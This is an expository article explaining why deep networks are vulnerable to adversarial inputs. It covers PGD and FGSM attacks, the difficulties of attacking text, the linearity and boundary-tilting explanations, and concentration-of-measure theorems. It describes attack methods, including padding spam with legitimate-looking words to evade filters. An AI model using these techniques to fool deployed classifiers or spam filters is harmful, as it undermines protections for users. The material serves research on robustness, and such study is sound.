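# Why deep networks can be fooled by adversarial inputs, and how attacks on text differ

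## What an adversarial input is, for images and for text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built to make a machine-learning model err, although the correct answer has not changed. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that the image-recognition network GoogLeNet classified correctly and changed its pixel values by less than the eye can detect. The network then classified it as a gibbon. Text classifiers have a similar weakness, and adding a few dozen well-chosen words to a spam message can get it past a filter. Deep networks, the many-layered models behind present-day image recognition and language systems, have shown this weakness since researchers first tested them for it in 2013, and there is still no agreed explanation.

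### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input is a list of numbers. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a research collection with ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers. A deep network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the network's parameters, written θ, and a network may have millions or billions of them. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the prediction f(x) is the class with the largest logit.

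Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on an input whose correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, turns the logits z into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the correct label:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The loss is near zero when the network puts almost all the probability on y, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks toward zero. A training algorithm calculates how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, repeating this many thousands of times.

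The same calculus works when the parameters are fixed and the input varies. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, lists the rate at which the loss changes with each input number. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of these numbers, and one backward pass through the network computes all the rates. An attacker uses this gradient to change the picture so that the loss rises, whereas training changes the parameters to lower the loss.

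### The formal definition

Suppose a classifier f correctly assigns the label y to an input x, so that f(x) = y. An altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if the perturbation δ belongs to a set S of allowed changes, the true label of x + δ is still y, and f(x + δ) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, f(x + δ) must also equal a particular wrong label that the attacker chooses. The set S comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which uses it to specify exactly what an attacker may do.

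The true label is hard to check because nobody has a formula for what a photograph shows. For one experiment in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) invented a task whose correct answer depends on sums of groups of input numbers, so they could recompute it after every attack. With real photographs, researchers instead choose S so small that the label is very unlikely to have changed. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier evaluation that made S too large, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of little more than 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label reliably.

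For images, S is nearly always a norm bound, a limit ε on the size of δ. Researchers measure that size in several ways. For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) gives the usual limits for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Norm | What it measures | CIFAR-10 limit | ImageNet limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any pixel value | 8/255 | 4/255 |
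| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| ℓ1 | The sum of the absolute changes | 12 | 40 |

A model's score under one of these limits indicates little about its score under another. For example, a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 limit.

The argument that such changes are harmless is strongest when they are very small. Digital images commonly store each value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels and discards any finer differences. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should therefore not respond to differences below that precision. Their panda perturbation had an ε of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers.

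### Projected gradient descent

An attacker has to search S. For this, most of the image literature uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step version of the earlier fast gradient sign method. For an ℓ∞ bound, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Run the network forward and backward to obtain the input gradient.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
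4. If any value now lies more than ε from where it began, put it back at the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds. An attacker with time to spare restarts from other random points and keeps the most damaging result.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

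*Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) writes the projection as clipping each coordinate to the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2. A pixel with an original value of 120 can then take any value from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient is positive at every step, the first five steps bring it to 127. The sixth brings it to 129, which is clipped to 128, and it stays there after the seventh.

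PGD is not guaranteed to find the point in S with the highest loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at widely separated points with almost the same loss. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that rare, far worse points might exist. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). An attack can prove that a model is vulnerable, but its failure doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the attack may have been poor. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that re-tests published defences with a fixed ensemble of four attacks, lists four CIFAR-10 defences that classify fewer than 2% of attacked images correctly.

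### Why text has no obvious small change

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each often a word or part of one. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers from a table learned in training. In Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, the vocabulary has more than 128,000 tokens and each vector has 4,096 numbers. The arithmetic after this step is as smooth as it is for images, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings.

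A shifted word vector is hard to turn back into text. For example, if a classifier labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, PGD can shift the vector for "funny" in "The film is now funny" slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The resulting list of 4,096 numbers almost certainly matches no row of the table, and if the shift is small enough, rounding to the nearest row gives "funny" again. The smallest edit anyone can make to the text itself is a whole character or token. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, name this mismatch as a main reason why image attacks do not carry over directly.

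There is also no obvious way to measure the size of such edits. Changing one letter of the sentence can make it read "The film is not funny", and a classifier that then switches to "unfavourable" has made no mistake. Replacing "film" with "motion picture" changes many letters but not the verdict on the film. Readers still understand "fumny", though they notice the misspelling. Counting changed letters or words therefore does not work for text as ε does for pixels. Zhang and colleagues add that a text edit can damage the meaning so badly that people can no longer give the original answer either. For this reason, an attack on a text classifier normally has to satisfy a semantic constraint, a requirement that the altered text keep the meaning of the original. How to test for that is disputed.

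### What the attacker knows, and the early work on spam

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients and can run PGD directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and must rely on the model's outputs for test inputs, or attack a stand-in model and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Anyone attacking an image classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what kind of pictures it learned from.

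Biggio and Roli also object to dating the subject from the discoveries about deep networks, and trace it instead to earlier work on spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) analysed a naive Bayes spam filter, which gives each word a weight according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The attacker knew all the weights, a white-box assumption. Each word change carried a penalty, and the attacker looked for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that would bring the message below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues observed that a spammer will not alter a message so far that it stops selling the product, which limits how much its meaning can change.

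A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* dropped the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the filter. They trained two filters on messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then padded spam with words typical of legitimate mail. An attacker with no feedback could choose words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam, and adding 150 or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either filter. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words. Adding random dictionary words helped the filters catch more spam, since much real spam already contained random words.

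### What Szegedy and colleagues found, and what needs explaining

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues began the deep-learning literature on adversarial examples, and gave them their name, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the image closest to the original that a network would assign to a chosen wrong class, using a general-purpose optimiser to find an approximate solution. They tested the attack on AlexNet, the network that had won wide attention for deep learning the year before, and produced altered photographs of assorted objects that it all labelled "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

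The effect also occurs in models other than AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues found it in a network of about a billion parameters and in simple linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers. Stevinson and colleagues attack vision transformers, a much later design that cuts an image into patches and processes them roughly as a language model processes tokens. Neither depth nor the quirks of one architecture can therefore fully explain the effect.

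Adversarial perturbations look like noise, but Szegedy and colleagues found random distortion far less damaging. Goodfellow and colleagues examined a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, which is simple enough that they could compute the most harmful perturbation exactly. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though a person looking at the perturbation would not connect it with either digit. Training on noise didn't help much either, since a network they trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial ones. The damage evidently depends on the direction of the change, and the harmful directions mean nothing to a human observer.

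Adversarial examples also often transfer from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one network frequently fooled others with different layers, and even networks trained on a separate half of the data. This would be unlikely if each network simply had its own random flaws.

Finally, the weakness is expensive to remove. The most direct remedy is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

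$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the worst allowed perturbation of each training image, in practice with PGD, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. New attacks have to be computed as the parameters change. With seven PGD steps per image, each update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

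Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack, and attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns wrong. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a wide network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 45.8%, which corresponds to an attack success rate of about 48%.

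Later work has improved on that considerably. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, still listed first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. An ordinarily trained network has 94.78% and 0%. But the top model was trained with 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and it still fails on more than a quarter of attacked images. The loss of accuracy on clean images also persists. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture. On clean images, the adversarially trained models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches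 only, the range is 4 to 14 points.

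## The view that networks behave almost linearly in many dimensions

The first guess about the cause of adversarial examples was that deep networks are too irregular. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the examples lie in tiny pockets of the input space, so rare that ordinary testing never hits one, yet so densely scattered that every image has one nearby, much as every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that a network's output changes almost in proportion to its input over the distances that matter, and that such a function is fragile when it has many inputs.

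### A linear unit with many inputs

A linear unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The output then moves by the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ, and each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The worst perturbation is therefore δ = ε sign(w), and it shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

$$w \cdot (x+\delta) - w \cdot x = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

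The limit ε applies to each input separately, so adding inputs adds terms to the sum without changing the limit.

GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 inputs. Suppose a linear unit has that many inputs and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each input by 1/255, one step in an 8-bit image, can shift the output by at most 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If each input instead moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller. This would explain why random noise does much less harm than a chosen perturbation of the same size.

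### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network isn't linear, but a smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. For a small δ,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The entries of the gradient now take the place of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the worst perturbation as

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

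The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is PGD with a single step of size ε and no random start. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make the panda perturbation. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the method finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. For a deep network, it works well only if the gradient at the original image is still roughly right at the altered one, so its success rate tests the hypothesis that networks behave almost linearly.

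On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one step with ε = 0.25 made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1, on pictures whose pixel values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the near-linear behavior that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to attack. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, largely because it makes training easier. A network of ReLUs is exactly linear as long as the same units stay active.

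The hypothesis also predicts that adversarial examples fill broad regions, because any large enough perturbation that points even partly along the gradient should raise the loss. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along one direction for a single digit, the logits followed nearly straight segments, and the network misclassified the digit over a wide range of ε.

To explain transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks all resemble the linear classifier one would fit to the same data. They gave adversarial digits made for a deep network to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the radial basis function network. This supports the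 idea of a shared linear component, though they acknowledged that it doesn't account for every transferred error.

### Theorems about networks with random weights

Proving anything about the slope of a trained network is hard because its weights depend on the data in complicated ways. A series of papers has instead studied networks with random weights, like those of a network before training. Each network has a single output F(x), whose sign is the predicted class. A random network has learned nothing, so an adversarial example here is just an input near x at which F has the opposite sign. Distance is ℓ2 length, written ‖·‖, and d is the number of inputs.

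A linear model with weight vector w gives the output w·x for an input x. If w is random and the number of dimensions d is large, w is almost perpendicular to any fixed x, so the size of w·x is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The shortest perturbation that brings the output to zero runs along w and has length |w·x|/‖w‖, which is typically about ‖x‖/√d. For d = 150,528, that is about 0.26% of the length of x.

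Daniely and Schacham (*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020) proved that nearly the same distance is enough for most random ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. Their result holds for any distribution of inputs, so the network is at fault even if the task has a robust solution. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, 2021) showed that one gradient step suffices in wide two-layer networks, and described their theorems as confirming the linearity hypothesis. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, 2021) extended this to more layers. Montanari and Wu (*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, 2022) then removed the upper limit on width. They needed the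 network to be nearly linear along the gradient, where the attacker moves, rather than in every direction around the input.

All four papers study fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Image classifiers are more often convolutional, meaning that a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduced the distance from the input to such an example to the order of ‖x‖/√d and showed that a single gradient step can reach one.

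| Paper | Random network | Width of layers | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, fixed depth | Shrinks sharply at each layer | ReLU | Many tiny gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, two layers | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU also greater than d | Smooth or ReLU | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, fixed depth | No exponential gap between layers | ReLU | One gradient step |
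| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, two or more layers | No upper limit | Very general | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional, fixed depth | No upper limit | ReLU | None given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth | Must not grow much between layers | Smooth, not ReLU | One gradient step |

Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues showed that if the depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network may give nearly the same output for every input, in which case it has no adversarial examples.

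### Why one short walk flips the answer

Daniely and Mehalel outline their proof for an attacker who follows the gradient continuously. The proof uses three facts that each hold with high probability. The constants a and C depend on the architecture but not on the size of the picture.

1. **The output is bounded:** |F(x)| ≤ a. The last layer adds up many terms with random signs, which mostly cancel.
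2. **The gradient is large:** ‖∇F(x)‖ ≥ C. No layer shrinks a typical vector by more than a constant factor, so a fixed number of layers cannot shrink the gradient to almost nothing.
3. **The gradient barely changes nearby:** at every point x′ within a distance 2a/C of x, ‖∇F(x′) − ∇F(x)‖ ≤ C/3. The gradient spreads thinly over a great many coordinates, which limits the effect of the units whose slopes change.

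The second and third facts together mean that the gradient has a length of at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 everywhere within that distance. If F(x) is positive, an attacker who walks downhill for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

The output started at no more than a, so it is now negative. For example, with a = 1 and C = 1/2, a walk of length 4 lowers the output by at least 4/3. The walk doesn't need to be longer for a picture with a million inputs than for one with a thousand, but the picture's length grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the perturbation becomes smaller relative to the picture. The full theorem replaces the walk with a single step of bounded length, which flips the output's sign with probability at least 0.95.

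"Almost linear" here means only that the slope changes by no more than a third over the distance the attacker travels. To prove this, Daniely and Mehalel assume that the network has a fixed depth and that the number of channels (the values stored at each position) does not grow much from layer to layer. They also assume that the number of channels in every layer, including the input, is at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. A photograph has three colour channels at any resolution, so the theorem does not cover large enough photographs.

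The activation function must be zero at zero and twice differentiable, with bounded first and second derivatives. Its slope also must not be close to zero at both r and −r for any number r. Smooth versions of ReLU meet these conditions, but ReLU itself does not, because it has a kink at zero. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result still holds for ReLU.

### The boundary-tilting objection

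Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original argument accounts for the shift in the output but not for the size of the output itself. More inputs make w·x larger too. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, they argued, the ratio of the shift to the output stays constant. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about 51 times as many inputs, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

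Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much the terms of w·x cancel. In the example with 150,528 inputs, suppose every pixel value is either 0.5 or −0.5. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the output is typically about 1.9, and a shift of 5.9 easily reverses it. If every weight matches the sign of its pixel, the output is about 753, and the same shift hardly matters. Random weights belong to the first case, which is why the theorems get stronger as d grows. Enlarging a digit repeats the same evidence over more pixels, so w·x grows as fast as the shift an attacker can cause.

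Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image had 10,000 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right. To change its output, an attacker has to lighten a black right half past mid-grey, at which point a person would also change their answer. High-dimensional linearity is therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had said.

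Their own explanation starts from the fact that natural data vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A decision boundary is the surface on which a classifier switches from one class to another. Tilting it towards a direction of low variance hardly affects the classifier's accuracy but can bring the boundary very close to the data. In one calculation, the data had a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed the labels of only 0.2% of the points. If the untilted boundary runs midway between the two class centres, this tilt brings it more than six times closer to each centre.

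A classifier might tilt like this because of overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with noise and trained two linear classifiers. One could leave some training errors uncorrected, and its boundary stayed within about 3 degrees of the original. The other had to fit every training image, including the noise. Its boundary tilted by about 87 degrees, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled it. Tanay and Griffin conjectured that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same problem.

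The conjecture does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between models because, as Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued, models that overfit have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes. Boundary tilting is still a serious correction to their theory, which left out the condition that the boundary must lie close to the data. Linearity allows many small changes to add up, but the total matters only if that condition holds. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to defences and conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

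### How linear trained networks are

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that if trained networks were truly linear, one gradient step would do as much damage as many, yet PGD, which takes many steps, is clearly stronger than FGSM, which takes one. This difference matters most for defended networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Bubeck and colleagues point out that networks trained this way still fail under attacks with many steps, and that nobody has a full theoretical explanation. Near-linearity thus describes ordinarily trained networks better than those trained to withstand a single-step attack.

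Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested linearity directly. Their algorithm divides the straight line between two inputs into the exact segments on which a ReLU network is linear. They found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions, and that moving in the FGSM direction crosses more regions than moving in a random one. They concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

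That refutes exact linearity, but the theorems don't require it. Bartlett and colleagues allow the gradient to jump as ReLUs switch on and off, provided that the total change is small compared with the gradient itself. Counting regions doesn't measure how much the gradient changes from one to the next.

Newer measurements support one half of the original hypothesis and complicate the other. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. In an ordinarily trained network, they found about 50 such directions before the perturbations became noticeable to the eye, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions too. This is the broad region that Goodfellow and colleagues predicted, and it is hard to reconcile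 with the idea that adversarial inputs lie in isolated pockets.

Adversarial training, however, made the boundaries flatter as well as more distant from the inputs. If linearity itself were the problem, the robust network should have had the more curved boundary. The problem seems instead to be a slope that is steep compared with the output. For a linear unit, an input x lies at distance |w·x|/‖w‖ from the boundary, which is small when the slope ‖w‖ is large relative to the output |w·x|. A flat boundary can therefore be far from the input if the slope is small enough.

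*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), by contrast, seems to support the linear view. It reports that training data designed to make a network more linear also made it more vulnerable to FGSM. But the paper measures linearity by vulnerability to FGSM, so the result is partly circular.

### From random weights to trained ones

The theorems leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity of a random network, as Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge. Daniely and Schacham partly address this. Their proof relies on a property that random weight matrices almost always have, but the weights need not be random. The property is roughly that no layer loses any direction of its output even when many of its inputs are switched off. They also trained networks of two to eight layers to distinguish odd digits from even ones, and then attacked 1,000 digits. For most digits, a perturbation only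 a few units long was enough to fool the network, while the digits had length 28.

Other results require only some layers to be random. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) allows any weights in the output layer of a ReLU network but keeps the earlier layers random. For activations with σ(−x) = −σ(x), Daniely needs only a random first layer, with the later layers independent of it. His proof uses concentration of measure, a general property of high-dimensional spaces, and does not depend on near-linearity. Adversarial examples can therefore exist for other reasons, although his argument gives no method for finding them.

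For fully trained networks, Montanari and Wu cite a proof by Vardi and colleagues that two-layer ReLU networks are fragile if they fit their training data perfectly and the number of training examples is at most √d, where d is the number of values in each input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the limit is 55 images, about a thousandth of the CIFAR-10 training set.

Random networks also cannot account for transfer. Two networks with independent random weights have almost perpendicular gradients, so a small perturbation that changes one network's answer usually doesn't change the other's. Trained networks often do share adversarial examples, so training must have given them similar sensitivities. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to both networks resembling the same linear classifier, but near-linearity alone doesn't determine that classifier's weights, which come from the data.

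## The view that high-dimensional data makes nearby errors unavoidable

The theorems about random networks trace adversarial examples to a network's weights. Another group of theorems, mostly from 2018, traces them to the data and assumes almost nothing about the classifier. In a space with many dimensions, a small set of inputs can lie close to nearly all the others. If those are the inputs a classifier gets wrong, almost every input has a mistake nearby, whatever the architecture or training method.

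### How a small set can be close to almost everything

The squared coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.018. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north.

Now take the southern half of the sphere and add every point within a distance ε of it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use the fact that the enlarged region covers at least this share of the sphere:

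$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

On a sphere in three dimensions, going 0.1 past the equator raises the share of the surface included from 50% to 55%. In 3,072 dimensions, the same step includes all but about one point in seven million. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, where "measure" means the size or probability of a set.

The shape of the set doesn't matter, because any set that covers half of the sphere, even thousands of scattered patches, grows at least as much as the southern half does under the same enlargement. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape of a given size grows least when enlarged. On the sphere, that shape is a round cap, such as the southern half. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that isoperimetry is also a key assumption behind the universal law of robustness, a theorem about parameter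 counts.

The same reasoning works for sets much smaller than half. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, considered a classifier that errs on a share μ of the sphere. They showed that the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With an error rate of 1% and d = 3,072, this comes to 0.042, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million, a ten-thousandfold improvement, only doubles the distance to 0.086.

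*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any concentrated space. Let α(b) be the largest share of the probability that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of it. In a concentrated space, α(b) is tiny even for small b.

1. Suppose the error rate is greater than α(b), and suppose that at least half of all inputs were farther than b from every error. All but a share α(b) of the space would then lie within b of these safe inputs. The errors take up more than that share, so at least one error would lie within b of a safe input, which is a contradiction. More than half of all inputs must therefore have an error within b.
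2. Those inputs make up more than half of the space, so all but a share α(b₂) of the space lies within b₂ of them, and hence within b + b₂ of an error.

This shows that the errors exist, but an attacker still has to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proved that an attacker can find them in polynomial time when the input's coordinates are independent.

### The concentric-spheres experiment

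Gilmer and colleagues also built a task whose geometry they knew exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which sphere the point came from. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so that the correct answer cannot change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. If the network's true error rate was one in ten million, the formula above puts the limit at about 0.23, so the errors were not much closer than the geometry requires. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the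 attack found no errors in the trained network.

Gilmer and colleagues trained three architectures on data sets of various sizes and found that the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum each time. They concluded that the only way to increase this distance much on this task is to make far fewer errors.

That is possible because the task can be solved perfectly by computing the length of the input and comparing it with, say, 1.15. One of the three architectures, which squares the values in its hidden layer, learned an error-free boundary from 50 million points. With only a million, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but it had adversarial examples. Its boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the 500 axes had the wrong length. These mistakes average out on a random point, but an attacker can move the point along the worst axes.

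*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) solves the task with a modest amount of data by comparing distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. A small perturbation hardly changes either distance. Concentration therefore puts any errors a classifier makes close to most inputs, but it doesn't force the classifier to make errors.

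### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

Shafahi and colleagues proved a result that needs no initial errors. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image is a point in a d-dimensional cube. Let U be the highest density that a class of images reaches anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread, and suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. Now draw a random image from the class. The theorem gives a minimum probability that the classifier either gets this image wrong or assigns a different label to some point within an ℓ2 distance ε:

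$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects an error in the exponent of the original statement.

With U = 1, the usual CIFAR-10 limit of ε = 0.5 gives a probability of at least 85% for any number of pixels. But U = 1 means that the class consists of random static. If a class's images are concentrated in a small part of the cube, U can be so large that the formula falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues note that the theorem is also weak for ℓ∞ limits, to which the same formula applies. At ε = 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for static.

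Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces each image from k random numbers with a Gaussian distribution. Smoothness can mean, for example, that a change of length t in those numbers changes the image by at most Lt, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant. Under these assumptions, if no class makes up more than half of the images, at least 83% of images lie within 2L of one that the classifier labels differently. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √k, so for L = 1 the distance 2L is about 20% of the image's length when k = 100 and 2% when k = 10,000.

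Their work also offers an explanation of transfer, where an input that fools one classifier also fools another. If two classifiers disagree on only a small share of images, most images have a single small perturbation that changes both answers.

Both theorems count any change of label as a success for the attacker. But if a classifier is always right, its label changes only when the correct label does, so the altered image is not an adversarial example. For such a classifier, the theorems prove that the true classes lie very close together. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and conclude that if small changes do not fool people, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many random inputs.

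| Result | Condition on the data | Condition on the classifier | Conclusion | Left open for a particular trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over a sphere | Errs on a fixed share of inputs | Mean distance to an error shrinks like 1/√d | Whether it makes any errors |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Error rate above α(b) | Nearly every input is close to an error | Whether its inputs are concentrated |
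| Shafahi and colleagues | Limited density in the cube | Gives the class at most half of the cube | Most images are misclassified or close to another label | Whether that other label is wrong |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with Gaussian inputs | No class covers more than half of the images | Most images are close to another label | Why it fails well inside the limit |

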